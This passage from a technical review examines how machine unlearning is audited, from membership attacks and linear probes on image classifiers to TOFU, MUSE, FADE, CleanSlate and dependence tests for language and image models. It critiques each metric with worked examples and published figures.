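The table gives CIFAR-10 results, averaged over removing each of the ten classes in turn. The ordinary membership score is the share of forgotten images that a population attack classifies as unseen. All these models have a forget accuracy below 1%.

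| Model | Ordinary membership score (%) | Share taken for the nearest class (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 100.0 | 95.3 |
| Fine-tuning | 96.5 | 84.8 |
| Random relabelling | 95.0 | 49.2 |
| Sparsity-based | 100.0 | 14.2 |
| SCRUB | 85.0 | 10.2 |
| SalUn | 96.3 | 9.6 |

The sparsity-based method matches retraining on forget accuracy (to within a point) and on the ordinary attack, but only 14% of the forgotten images resemble their nearest class. Anyone who knows how a retrained model behaves could recognise this model as an unlearned one.

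A low share doesn't necessarily mean the model remembers automobiles, though. Random relabelling trains the model to call automobiles birds, frogs and ships about as often as trucks, which by itself lowers the share called trucks. The resulting difference from retraining counts against the method under the (ε, δ) definition, but it could come from a surviving memory or from damage done by the unlearning. The test also measures only one neighbouring class, which suits automobiles better than the willow trees in CIFAR-100. One unlearned model classified those as palm trees (25%), forests (17%), oaks (14%) and other classes.

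The attack doesn't need the provider's training data. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues split the CIFAR-10 training images in two, trained the original model on one part and gave the attacker the other. With one retrained model of their own, the attacker got a share of 83.1% for automobiles. The share was 66.8% after fine-tuning, 9.4% after SCRUB and 2.1% after SalUn.

### A remedy that copies the pattern

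The proposed remedy, Tilted REWeighting (TREW), trains the model to give forgotten images the outputs that a retrained model would probably give. It starts from the original model's probabilities p(y|x) for an image x, sets the forgotten class f to zero and rescales the rest:

p̃(y|x) = p(y|x) / (1 − p(f|x))

If the original model gives a photograph a probability of 90% for automobile and 6% for truck, the rescaled probability for truck is 60%. Retrained models favour similar classes more strongly than this, so TREW tilts the probabilities towards them:

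q(y|x) ∝ p̃(y|x) · e^(β·s_y)

Here s_y measures how similar class y is to the forgotten class, based on the weights of the network's last layer, and β sets the strength of the tilt. With the default β of 10, trucks get about 1.4 times the average weight of the other eight classes. If those eight had equal weights, the probability of truck for the photograph would rise from 60% to about 68%. The provider then fine-tunes the model towards q on the forget set and towards the correct labels on the retain set.

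The tilt matters a great deal for automobiles:

| β | Retain accuracy (%) | Share taken for trucks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.4 | 47.2 |
| 5 | 94.4 | 76.1 |
| 10 | 94.3 | 82.1 |
| 15 | 93.8 | 87.8 |
| 20 | 77.7 | 98.6 |

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues describe the last row as the most robust, apart from its loss of accuracy. But the retrained model's share is 90.1%, so a β of 20 overshoots it and a β of 15 comes closest.

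Averaged over the ten classes, TREW has a share of 95.8%, almost the same as retraining. This average hides larger differences in individual classes. TREW was 6.5 points below retraining in the main experiment on automobiles, so it must have been above retraining for some other classes. Because TREW was designed around this test, it should also be evaluated with a different one. Under the per-example attack U-LiRA, with three shadow models on each side, the attacker was right 71.1% of the time against TREW, 71.9% against SCRUB and 97.5% against SalUn, where 50% is ideal. TREW's large advantage over SCRUB on the first test nearly disappears on this one. A variant of TREW that updates only two randomly chosen layers did somewhat better, at 67.7%.

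### Looking at the features

Most of a classifier's layers turn an image into a list of numbers, called features, and the last layer turns the features into a score for each class. If unlearning changes only the last layer, the features still contain everything the original model learned about automobiles. The April 2026 study *An Illusion of Unlearning?* used two tests to look for this remaining information.

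A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the model's features. The auditor freezes the layers that produce the features φ(x) and replaces the last layer with a new one, W·φ(x) + b, trained on the full training data, including the forgotten class. The auditor then measures the probe's accuracy on test images of that class.

Nearest-class-centre classification trains nothing. The auditor averages the features of each class's training images to get a centre μ_k, and assigns a test image to the class whose centre is nearest:

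predicted class = the k that minimises ‖φ(x) − μ_k‖

On CIFAR-10 with one class removed, random relabelling and SalUn both reduced forget accuracy to zero, but the probe still classified about 92.5% of the forgotten class correctly, compared with 94% for the original model. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* concludes that such methods mostly disconnect the last layer from features that still distinguish the class from the others.

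The paper explains this with neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in training. The features of each class gather tightly around their centre, and the last layer's weights w_k for the class point in the same direction as the centre. If the centres stay fixed while gradient ascent unlearns class k, the best new weights are

w_k = −(1 − γ)·μ_k, with γ between 0 and 1

The score of a typical automobile for its own class is then w_k·μ_k = −(1 − γ)·‖μ_k‖². The class's weights point exactly opposite to the typical automobile's features, and every other class's weights make a smaller angle with those features. A model that compares angles therefore never predicts "automobile", even though the features haven't changed.

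An experiment confirmed that changing only the last layer is enough to pass the usual test. When seven unlearning methods were limited to that layer, forget accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.01% or less, and accuracy on the other nine classes was between 93.1% and 94.5%, about the same as the original model's. The resulting models' features were identical to the original's.

### What a model that never had the class can do

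High probe accuracy sounds like proof of remaining knowledge, but the probe itself trains on thousands of labelled automobiles. A network that has learned to recognise trucks has features for wheels and windows, and those may be enough to separate automobiles too. An auditor should therefore count only the excess:

evidence of residue = probe accuracy of the unlearned model − probe accuracy of the retrained model

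*An Illusion of Unlearning?* includes retrained models, so this comparison is possible. The table covers seven unlearning methods and adds Tiny-ImageNet:

| Dataset and number of classes removed | Probe, retrained (%) | Probe, seven methods (%) | Methods above retraining, probe | Methods above retraining, nearest centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1 | 77.4 | 61.8 to 92.6 | 4 | 6 |
| CIFAR-10, 3 | 67.3 | 70.6 to 90.4 | 7 | 7 |
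| CIFAR-100, 1 | 85.2 | 67.0 to 79.0 | 0 | 5 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 | 60.9 | 62.3 to 74.5 | 7 | 6 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1 | 46.4 | 55.6 to 61.2 | 7 | 0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 20 | 30.4 | 54.7 to 63.8 | 7 | 4 |

On CIFAR-100 with one class removed, the probe was more accurate on the retrained model than on any unlearned one, and its accuracy there also exceeded the original model's 75%. The paper's opening chart uses this setting to illustrate incomplete forgetting, but by this measure there is no evidence of residue in the unlearned models.

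The two tests also give conflicting results for single classes. On CIFAR-100, random relabelling scores 6 points below retraining with the probe but 17 points above it with nearest centre. On Tiny-ImageNet, all seven methods score above retraining with the probe, and none do with nearest centre. Tiny-ImageNet has only 50 test images per class, so a difference of ten points could easily be due to chance.

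Removing several classes gives a clearer result. When 20 classes were removed from Tiny-ImageNet, the probe was 24 to 33 points more accurate on the unlearned models than on the retrained one. This is probably because the retrained model had fewer related images from which to learn useful features, while the unlearned models keep the features that the original learned from the forget set. Some methods, notably fine-tuning, hadn't reached zero forget accuracy. But the probe was also more accurate on the models unlearned with NegGrad+, which had reached zero, and random relabelling, which was within a point of it.

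The paper's retrained models also have high probe accuracy, but the paper treats this as a defect of retraining and proposes a way to score lower. Its class-mean-features (CMF) method fixes each class's last-layer weights to that class's centre, so unlearning has to move the features rather than only the last-layer weights. Combined with UNSIR, this cut probe accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class to 31%. Random relabelling with CMF, however, scored 86%, above the retrained model's 77%, despite the paper's claim that its CMF methods consistently score well below retraining. The relabelled model's ordinary forget accuracy was also still 81%.

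Pushing the features below the retrained model's level makes sense if the provider wants the model to be bad at recognising automobiles. But if the aim is to match a model that never trained on automobiles, 31% is 46 points too low, which is over-unlearning.

### A hundred ImageNet classes

Most tests of class removal use small datasets. Kim, Cha and Kim (2025), in *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, removed 100 random classes from models trained on ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million images. They compared features with centred kernel alignment (CKA). For a set of images, let K_ij be the similarity between images i and j according to one model's features, and L_ij the same for another model. After centring both tables of similarities,

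CKA = Σ K_ij·L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² · Σ L_ij²)

The CKA score is 1 if the images have the same pattern of similarity in both models. Because CKA compares pairs of images, reordering a model's units doesn't change the score, which avoids the main weakness of activation distance.

These are some of the results for a ResNet-50. Pseudo-labelling relabels each forgotten image as the remaining class that the original model ranks highest, and DUCK moves the image's features towards the nearest wrong class. The CKA columns use images from two other datasets, Office-Home (household objects) and CUB (birds).

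| Model | Forget accuracy (%) | Retain accuracy (%) | CKA with retrained, objects (%) | CKA with retrained, birds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.2 | 80.1 | 89.8 | 82.1 |
| Retrained | 0.0 | 76.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 1.0 | 79.5 | 91.6 | 84.7 |
| DUCK | 0.9 | 74.6 | 90.7 | 83.2 |
| SCRUB | 1.1 | 67.3 | 68.9 | 63.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 1.5 | 11.4 | 8.3 | 9.8 |

Gradient ascent made the model unusable, yet the model's ordinary membership score was 98%, close to the retrained model's 100%. Retain accuracy also fell below 20% with random relabelling and SalUn, although both methods do well on CIFAR-10.

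The baseline for comparison is the original model, which is already 82% to 90% similar to the retrained model before any unlearning. Pseudo-labelling and DUCK raise that similarity by one to three points, while the other methods lower it. Both successful methods send forgotten images to a similar remaining class, as retraining does. That isn't enough to guarantee an improvement, because SCAR also pushes features towards wrong classes and ended up less similar to the retrained model.

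Kim and colleagues stress that every unlearned model was more similar to the original than to the retrained model, but this is weaker evidence than it appears. An unlearned model starts from the original model's weights, so it inherits the effects of that model's random seed, most of which have nothing to do with the removed classes. In addition, the 100% in the table is the retrained model's similarity to itself. The fair target is the similarity between two models retrained with different seeds, which may be well below 100%.

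Another of their tests is more convincing because it measures how far each unlearned model's score exceeds a retrained model's. They used each model's features to identify bird species by majority vote among the five most similar labelled images. The original model got 43.4% right and the retrained one 36.9%, so training on the removed classes had helped. Pseudo-labelling kept nearly all of that advantage, at 43.3%, and DUCK kept about a third, at 39.0%. This test also needs more than one retrained model to show how much such scores vary.

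Removing classes at random makes the test too easy, because many similar classes stay in the data. Kim and colleagues therefore also removed the ImageNet classes most similar to those in the second dataset, which makes the original and retrained models' features differ more. As they increased the number of removed classes from 100 to 300, pseudo-labelling and DUCK still matched the retrained model's accuracies, but their features became less like the retrained model's. As in the probe experiments, removing a large group of related classes revealed differences that could stay hidden when only one class was removed.

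Once the models exist, the feature comparison takes little computation. On the bird images it took 38 seconds, compared with about 17 minutes for measuring the accuracies on ImageNet. Most of the time goes into producing the retrained model, which took 78 hours, compared with half an hour for pseudo-labelling.

### Relearning the class

An older way to look for residue is to train the unlearned model on the forgotten data again and count the passes until its accuracy recovers. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* considers this relearning time unsuitable because accuracy on a forgotten class is so easy to restore. If both an unlearned and a retrained model recover within a pass or two, the count can't distinguish them. The count also changes with the learning rate. And training on real automobile images teaches the model about automobiles, so some of the recovered accuracy comes from new learning.

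In September 2026, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, published an audit that relearns a class without any images of it. The auditor needs the unlearned model's weights and the name of the missing class:

1. Generate random feature vectors and let the model's last layer classify them, until each remaining class has a large pool (500,000 vectors on CIFAR-10).
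2. From each pool, keep the 500 vectors with the highest confidence under their assigned label.
3. Take the 500 with the lowest confidence and relabel them as the forgotten class.
4. Retrain only the last layer on these vectors.
5. Measure accuracy on real test images.

The low-confidence vectors are near the boundaries between classes. If the features of real automobiles are still near those boundaries, the new last layer may recognise them.

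The recovery score, which the paper calls the Relearning Score (RS), rewards a rise in forget accuracy and penalises a fall in retain accuracy. With accuracies between 0 and 1,

R_f = max(0, forget accuracy after − forget accuracy before)

R_r = 1 − max(0, retain accuracy before − retain accuracy after)

RS = 2·R_r·R_f / (R_r + R_f)

If forget accuracy rises from 0 to 33% while retain accuracy falls by three points, R_f is 0.33, R_r is 0.97 and RS is 0.49. RS can therefore look high when the model has relearned only a third of the class. A second score, ΔRS, subtracts the RS of a model retrained without the same class. This corrects for the recovery that any good features would allow, and ΔRS has a finer scale than a count of passes.

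These are averages over the ten CIFAR-10 classes for a ResNet-18. DELETE is a recent method that trains the model to imitate the original model's outputs with the forgotten class left out.

| Model | Forget accuracy before (%) | Forget accuracy after (%) | RS | ΔRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.0 | 32.7 | 0.48 | 0 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.0 | 23.1 | 0.37 | −0.11 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.0 | 32.0 | 0.47 | −0.01 |
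| SCRUB | 0.0 | 33.2 | 0.49 | +0.01 |
| SalUn | 8.4 | 80.9 | 0.82 | +0.34 |
| Bad Teacher | 1.1 | 96.2 | 0.95 | +0.47 |
| DELETE | 0.0 | 95.2 | 0.96 | +0.48 |

Fine-tuning, SCRUB and DELETE all have zero accuracy on the removed class, but the relearning audit reveals a difference that the usual accuracy table doesn't show: only the DELETE model relearns the class much more easily than a retrained model does.

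Dehghani and colleagues report the highest ΔRS among the classes as a worst case. The highest of ten noisy differences is usually above zero even for a method that matches retraining on average. For example, fine-tuning's maximum is +0.18, but its average is slightly negative. Repeating the audit with new random vectors usually changed RS very little, but the repeats used the same trained models, so they don't measure how much retrained models differ from one another.

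A high ΔRS may also have more than one cause. After Bad Teacher, the model's average confidence was 26% on forgotten images, compared with 96% on correctly classified retained ones. An audit that relabels uncertain regions as the forgotten class will find such images easily. Bad Teacher's excess therefore probably comes partly from the unlearning method and only partly from what remains of the original training, though it still distinguishes the model from a retrained one.

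A low score is even harder to interpret, because a failure to relearn a class may only mean that the auditor generated the wrong vectors. For a Bad Teacher model that had unlearned horses, the audit brought accuracy on horses to 98.6% with ordinary random vectors. When Dehghani and colleagues made all the vectors' entries positive and left everything else unchanged, including the model's features, accuracy reached only 0.1%.

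Results are less reliable when several classes are removed at once, because the auditor has to guess which uncertain vectors belong to which missing class. DELETE and the retrained model both scored zero with five CIFAR-100 classes removed, but DELETE scored 0.28 with ten removed. Dehghani and colleagues warn against interpreting the higher score as weaker forgetting.

### When the retrained model isn't a clean reference

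The same study ran linear probes on a Swin-T, a kind of transformer, trained on Tiny-ImageNet. Nearly all the unlearned models had a forget accuracy of zero. Averaged over ten forgotten classes, the probe's accuracy ranged from 74% for SCRUB to 89% for Bad Teacher. The probe got 88% on the retrained models, and only Bad Teacher exceeded that, by four test images out of 500, so high probe accuracy alone doesn't show a failure to forget. The recovery score also has to be compared with retraining, since the retrained models averaged 0.85 and those unlearned by fine-tuning only 0.69.

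Pretraining may explain why the retrained models did so well. The Swin-T's original accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet was 86%, while a ResNet-18 trained on the same images reached 71%, which suggests that the Swin-T started from weights trained on a larger collection. If that collection included the forgotten classes, even the retrained model had learned from them, and subtracting its score would hide information about those classes that remains in the unlearned model.

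Kim and colleagues trained their ResNet-50 from scratch, so the reference model retrained without the removed classes never saw them. Their two other networks, a Swin-T and a ConvNeXt, started from weights trained on ImageNet-21K, which contains most of the ImageNet-1K classes. Retraining those networks on 900 classes removes the other 100 only from the last stage of training. To test whether a class is gone from the whole model, an auditor would have to repeat the pretraining without it.

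## When retraining is too expensive: language models and audits without a reference

An auditor can retrain a small image classifier several times and compare the results. A large language model is trained on trillions of words, and no provider will repeat that training for every deletion request. The forget set is also harder to define. For the age classifier, it is a known list of the withdrawn user's photographs, but text about a person in a language model's training data may include news articles, forum posts and copies of both, and usually nobody knows where all of it is.

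### A cheap reference from fine-tuning

Researchers avoid full retraining by fine-tuning a base model, which has finished its main training, on a new dataset that includes the forget set. To get the retrained model, they fine-tune the same base model on the rest of that dataset. Khan and colleagues used this shortcut for their vision-language models, and Hayes and colleagues used it to train shadow models for PaLM 2.

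*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), short for Task of Fictitious Unlearning, is the best-known benchmark of this kind, and *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* calls it the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models. The researchers had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. Because the authors don't exist, the base model can't already know about them. Fine-tuning raised Llama-2-7B's ROUGE score, which measures word overlap with the correct answers, from 0.36 to 0.98. The forget set covers 2, 10 or 20 authors (40, 200 or 400 questions).

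As with the pretrained image networks, a fine-tuned reference is clean only if the base model never trained on the forget set. TOFU's invented authors meet that condition, but a real person's biography might not. Results on TOFU may also not carry over to facts learned earlier in training. Yu and colleagues found that the order of training affects how well gradient ascent works, and TOFU's forget set is always learned in the last stage.

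### The truth ratio and forget quality

TOFU's main measure of forgetting starts with the truth ratio, which compares wrong answers with a right one. For a question q, let ã be a paraphrase of the correct answer and â one of five wrong answers written in the same style. Then

R = [average over the wrong answers of P(â | q)^(1/|â|)] / P(ã | q)^(1/|ã|)

where P is the probability the model gives to an answer and |a| is the answer's length in tokens, the words or pieces of words that the model handles. The exponent turns the probability of a whole answer into an average per token, so that long answers aren't at a disadvantage. Maini and colleagues use a paraphrase because fine-tuning raises the probability of the exact wording in the training data.

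Suppose the original model gives the paraphrase a per-token probability of 0.8 and the wrong answers 0.2 on average, so its truth ratio is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. A retrained model that can't distinguish the right answer from the wrong ones might give them all 0.4, for a ratio of 1.

To get from these ratios to forget quality, the auditor

1. computes the truth ratio of every forget question under the unlearned model and under the retrained model;
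2. finds, for each model, the share of questions with a ratio at or below each possible value;
3. takes the largest difference between the two shares, D, which is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic;
4. calculates the probability of a difference at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution.

That probability, the p-value, is the forget quality. A value near 1 means the test found no difference between the models, and a value below 0.05 conventionally counts as a detectable difference. The original model, compared with the retrained one on the 20-author forget set, had a forget quality of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹.

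A p-value depends on the number of questions as well as on distance, so it isn't a measure of distance. None of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tested reached a forget quality of 0.05 on the 2-author forget set, even after ten passes. Within months, *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reported 0.99 on the same set. With 40 questions, 0.99 corresponds to a D of 0.1. The same D on the 400 questions of the largest forget set would give a forget quality of about 0.04, which would fail the test. A high forget quality on two authors is therefore weak evidence of unlearning, and papers should report D next to the p-value.

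The test also ignores which question has which ratio. An unlearned model could retain information about one author and be badly wrong about another, while the retrained model happened to produce the same ratios on different questions. Forget quality would then be perfect, much as the accuracy gap can be zero when two models classify different photographs correctly.

TOFU measures damage to the model separately from forget quality. Its model utility score is the harmonic mean of answer probability, ROUGE and a rescaled truth ratio, each measured on the retained authors, real authors and general facts, so the score is low if any one of the nine numbers is close to zero. On the larger forget sets, the methods that reached a high forget quality left the model unusable.

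### The sign of the privacy-leakage score

*MUSE* (2024), a benchmark built on news articles and books, evaluates unlearning in six ways. One is a knowledge test, for which GPT-4 wrote questions about excerpts from the texts. Each answer is a short phrase copied from the excerpt, and common knowledge alone shouldn't be enough to find it.

Its privacy-leakage score uses a population attack. The attack compares the forget set with held-out texts of the same kind, and the result is an AUC. *MUSE* orients this AUC as the chance that a random forget text looks less like training data than a random held-out text. The score is the relative difference from the retrained model:

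privacy leakage = (AUC of unlearned − AUC of retrained) / AUC of retrained

Suppose the retrained model has an AUC of 0.5. If the unlearned model still retains most of the forget set, its AUC might be 0.1, for a score of −80%. If unlearning has made the forget set look even less like training data than texts the model never trained on, the AUC might be 0.9, for a score of +80%. A negative score therefore indicates too little unlearning, and a positive score too much.

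Positive and negative scores aren't always on the same scale. If the retrained model's AUC is 0.4, the score can range from −100% to +150%. As with any population attack, the score can also be zero even when the model remembers some texts, if it has over-unlearned others. Calibrating against the retrained model's AUC removes at least part of the error from poorly matched held-out texts, such as newer articles on different subjects.

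### Testing the metrics

*OpenUnlearning* (2025) combines such benchmarks, methods and measures in one framework, because papers had been using their own versions of each. It compares eight unlearning methods on ten measures and releases the resulting models so other researchers can try new measures on them.

The framework also evaluates the measures themselves, a step called meta-evaluation. A measure should be faithful, meaning that it separates models that trained on the target information from models that didn't. It should also be robust, meaning that a model that passes doesn't then fail after a small change, such as brief further training or storing its weights at lower precision.

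Forget quality can clearly separate an original model from a retrained one (p = 2 × 10⁻¹⁹). This check is necessary, but an unlearned model may differ from both. Unlearning can change only the outputs that a measure tests, which ordinary training with or without the data would not do.

### Forget quality depends on the reference answer

Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, found a case of this. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on TOFU and used gradient ascent to unlearn two authors. The base-10 logarithm of forget quality, for which zero is perfect, improved from −20.73 to −5.03 after unlearning, yet the model still gave some of the original answers word for word. When they computed forget quality with the original answers instead of paraphrases, its logarithm fell to −31.05.

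Gradient ascent had apparently changed the probabilities of the paraphrases much more than those of the sentences it was supposed to remove. TOFU uses paraphrases to detect knowledge that a model retains in other words, but here they caused the measure to miss what the model retained of the original sentences.

The example shows that an improvement in forget quality can be misleading. It doesn't show a failed model passing the test, because a score of −5.03 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.00001, far below 0.05. The size of the drop is also hard to interpret. With one truth ratio for each of 40 questions, the logarithm can't fall below about −22.7, so the calculation must have used more truth ratios than that.

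### FADE compares whole output distributions

Adding more reference answers would help, but forgotten information can reappear in countless wordings. Cho and colleagues instead let the models supply the answers. Their measure, Functional Alignment for Distributional Equivalence (FADE), samples answers from the retrained and unlearned models and checks how probable each model considers the other's answers:

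FADE = E[ln(pʳ(x) / pᵘ(x))] over answers x from the retrained model + E[ln(pᵘ(x) / pʳ(x))] over answers x from the unlearned model

Here pʳ and pᵘ are the probabilities under the retrained and unlearned models. Each term is a KL divergence, so FADE is zero only if pʳ and pᵘ are equal for every answer. Suppose the question is what an author's father did for a living. The retrained model assigns probability 0.5 to "dermatologist" and 0.5 to "accountant", while the unlearned model assigns them 0.9 and 0.1. The two terms are 0.51 and 0.37, so FADE is 0.88.

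The auditor samples 100 answers per question. Cho and colleagues also computed FADE between retrained models with different seeds and used the result as the realistic target.

One TOFU question is about the profession of an invented author's father. A retrained model's likeliest answers included videographer, dermatologist and massage therapist. Two other retrained models also gave these answers reasonable probability, so models that weren't trained on the answer tend to make similar guesses. The unlearned models produced responses that a retrained model would almost never give. After gradient ascent, the model kept repeating the word "narratives". After direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer one answer to another, it often declined to answer.

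None of the five methods came close to the target. Two of them, including gradient ascent, moved further away as unlearning continued. A method called inverted hinge loss had nearly perfect forget quality on 20 authors, but its model answered the question about the father's profession by only repeating the word "the".

Image generators gave a similar result. Cho and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on pictures in many artistic styles and then unlearned one style at a time. The usual test asks a classifier whether the pictures still have the forgotten style. These are some of the results for Monet:

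| Model | Pictures not classified as Monet (%) | FADE |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 84.4 |
| Retrained, different seed | 100 | 0.27 |
| SalUn | 74 | 214.6 |
| ESD | 100 | 180.9 |
| EDiff | 99 | 334.7 |

When prompted for a style it was never trained on, a retrained model generates images in some other recognisable style, and in much the same style for every seed. Models unlearned with ESD and EDiff instead ignore the requested style and produce images without any clear style. They pass the classifier test, but anyone who prompts them for a Monet can see that something has been removed.

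A clear advantage of FADE over forget quality and the accuracy gap is that remembering one author can't offset over-unlearning another, because neither term in FADE can be negative for any question. But a few answers to which one model gives almost no probability can dominate the average. Either memory or damage can also raise the score, so ESD's 180.9 doesn't mean that its model retains more about Monet than the original did. For diffusion models, which don't give exact probabilities, FADE also relies on an approximation based on how well each model removes noise from an image.

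Other researchers have started to use FADE. *TILDE* (2026), a method for removing concepts from image generators, reports it alongside older measures. But FADE still requires a retrained model, so a provider without one can't use it.

### When nobody has a list of what to forget

Maini and colleagues point out that TOFU supplies the forget set, but finding one is a separate problem. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) study that problem in *What to Forget in Unlearning?* with the CleanSlate benchmark. For example, a songwriter might ask a provider to stop its model from reproducing a song. The provider then has to decide which texts to put in the forget set, and the model should still be able to discuss the song.

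Song lyrics rarely appear in only one place. Jha and colleagues found passages from *Never Gonna Give You Up* in at least 147 documents in one training corpus, and on the web its words also appear in a Python file and a sandwich review. A work can also contain text older than itself. About 20% of a recent song by The Weeknd matched a corpus from before the song's release, because the song quotes a poem from 1910.

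CleanSlate covers 50 books and 4,616 songs from the American charts. For each work, the benchmark gives the model 100 characters and calculates the probability that the model continues with exactly the next 100. A passage counts as extractable if that probability is at least 0.001, or about one attempt in a thousand. Each unlearning request names 50 works that the model can partly reproduce. Afterward, passages from those works should no longer be extractable, while passages from other works still should be.

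Jha and colleagues tried three ways of searching a training corpus for the requested text, two based on keywords and one on exact matches. They also built forget sets directly from the test passages. No provider should evaluate a method this way, but it shows what happens when the search is perfect. The table gives averages over three models with 7 to 8 billion weights each. SimNPO trains the model to be less likely to produce the forget text, UNDIAL trains it on adjusted versions of its own outputs, and RMU disrupts its internal representations of the forget text.

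| Forget set | Unlearning method | Requested passages suppressed (%) | Other passages suppressed (%) | Change in general ability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | SimNPO | 10.5 | 18.7 | −0.2 |
| Keyword search | UNDIAL | 98.2 | 83.5 | −1.3 |
| Keyword search | RMU | 32.8 | 35.5 | −12.7 |
| Test passages | SimNPO | 100.0 | 84.9 | −5.1 |
| Test passages | UNDIAL | 100.0 | 84.1 | +0.1 |
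| Test passages | RMU | 67.5 | 66.1 | −5.9 |

The keyword search looked useless with SimNPO, but the same forget sets worked almost perfectly with UNDIAL, so a provider has to test the search and the unlearning method together. No combination was selective, because whenever the requested works became hard to extract, so did most of the others. Tests of general ability can miss this damage, since UNDIAL left general ability unchanged on average. The forget sets also differed in size, and a larger set means more training steps, so the table doesn't isolate the quality of the search.

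The models lost less of their knowledge about the works than of their ability to recite them. On 12,088 factual questions about the works' content, SimNPO with the test passages lowered the scores of the six models in the full experiment by 6.5 points on average. The score of one of the six, Qwen3-8B, fell by 21.9 points.

CleanSlate has no retrained model for comparison, so it assumes that an ideal model would reproduce the other works exactly as often as before. This assumption isn't quite right, because a model trained without every document that quotes a requested song might also be less able to recite other songs quoted in those documents. This overlap is unlikely to explain losses above 80%, but it could explain part of a small loss. The benchmark also measures suppression rather than removal, and a model that can still recite a song may have learned the words from somewhere else.

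### A test of dependence within the forget set

Some audits avoid retraining by comparing the forget set with other examples inside the unlearned model. *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, March 2026) presents one called Split-half Dependence Evaluation (SDE). It is based on the idea that examples used in the same training run leave a shared mark on the weights, so the model's features for them should be statistically dependent, while its features for examples it never trained on should be independent.

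The test has five steps:

1. Draw a subset of the forget set, usually 1,000 images, and two reference sets of the same size, one from the retain set and one from the test set.
2. Run all three through the unlearned model and record their features just before the last layer.
3. Split each set into two halves and measure the dependence between them. Shuffle the second half 200 times and measure again each time.
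4. Compare the forget subset's 200 values with those of each reference set, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If they are closer to the test set's values, count the subset as unseen.
5. Repeat with other subsets and report the share that count as unseen.

The measure of dependence is the Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC). For halves of n images each,

HSIC = Tr(K·H·L·H) / (n − 1)²

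K is a table of the similarities between every pair of images in the first half, and L is the corresponding table for the second half. Two images with features x and x′ have a similarity of exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²), where σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. H centres the tables, and Tr adds up the entries on the diagonal.

Zhang and colleagues first tried the test on retrained models, where they knew which subsets were unseen. They report F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms into one score. A perfect score is 1, and guessing gives about 0.5. With a ResNet-18 and subsets of 1,000 images, F1 was at least 0.95 on CIFAR-10 and about 1.00 on CIFAR-100. With a smaller network, F1 on CIFAR-10 was between 0.66 and 0.79. The test also worked less well early in training, when a model has memorised little.

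They then applied the test to unlearned models. The table shows the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a random 10% forgotten. Unroll is meant to reverse the forget set's effect on the training updates. The last column is the test's F1 on subsets of known origin in the same model.

| Model | Forget accuracy (%) | Ordinary attack success | Forget subsets counted as unseen (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
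| Retrained | 93.3 | 0.30 | 94.0 | 0.95 |
| Random relabelling | 98.6 | 0.29 | 83.2 | 0.91 |
| SalUn | 98.5 | 0.29 | 51.8 | 0.86 |
| Sparsity-based | 90.6 | 0.42 | 53.8 | 0.59 |
| Unroll | 99.2 | 0.30 | 4.4 | 0.90 |

The ordinary attack can't distinguish Unroll from retraining, but SDE classifies almost all of Unroll's forget subsets as training data. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Unroll would have passed existing measures. It would have passed the attack, but the six-point accuracy gap is already a warning. The F1 column is useful because it shows when to distrust the test, which was barely better than guessing on the sparsity-based model.

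### What the dependence test measures

The explanation in terms of dependence is doubtful. HSIC is designed for paired observations, such as the height and weight of the same person, but an image in one half has no natural partner in the other. The formula uses similarities within the first half and within the second, and never compares an image in one with an image in the other. Averaged over all possible shuffles, the result is exactly

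average HSIC = n²·(1 − k₁)·(1 − k₂) / (n − 1)³

where k₁ and k₂ are the average similarities within the two halves, counting each image's similarity to itself. This depends only on how spread out the features are. If the average similarity in both halves fell from 0.6 to 0.5, the average HSIC would rise by 56%, whatever the relation between the halves.

The paper's mathematical argument has a related gap. It eliminates the contribution from the rest of the training data by treating images from the two halves as independent draws, but the same step would also eliminate the subset's own contribution.

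The test can still be a good detector, probably because training pushes the features of training images further apart. But the auditor should read it as a test of spread. If one user's photographs all show the same face, their features will be close together even in the original model. Their HSIC will then be low, and the test could count them as unseen before any unlearning. Zhang and colleagues used only random forget sets, where this problem doesn't arise. The reference sets stand in for the retrained model, so they have to resemble the forget set in everything except membership. For a single user or class, the auditor would need reference sets with the same variety as the forget set.

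Damage to the features could have the same effect. Random relabelling does well in the table even though its forget accuracy is five points above the retrained model's. It may have removed the data's influence, or it may have pulled the features together while teaching the model random labels. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that SDE can't easily tell intended unlearning from general deterioration of the model.

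Once the features exist, testing 100 subsets of 1,000 images takes about 22 seconds, so an auditor loses little time by running the test. The results need careful interpretation because they vary a lot between runs. For example, SalUn's 51.8% has a standard deviation of 23 percentage points.

### SMI and the illusion of forgetting

Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, start from a different objection to membership inference. An attack usually learns to separate training examples from unseen ones, and an auditor then applies it to examples the model was meant to forget, which may resemble neither. If the attack fails, the auditor may mistakenly conclude that the model has forgotten the data, an error Sun and colleagues call illusory forgetting.

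They support the objection with a bound on the attack's error on the forget set. It is at most the error on the attack's own training data, plus a term for limited data, plus

√(½·D), with D = ln(the largest ratio between the probability of a feature in the attack's training data and in the forget set)

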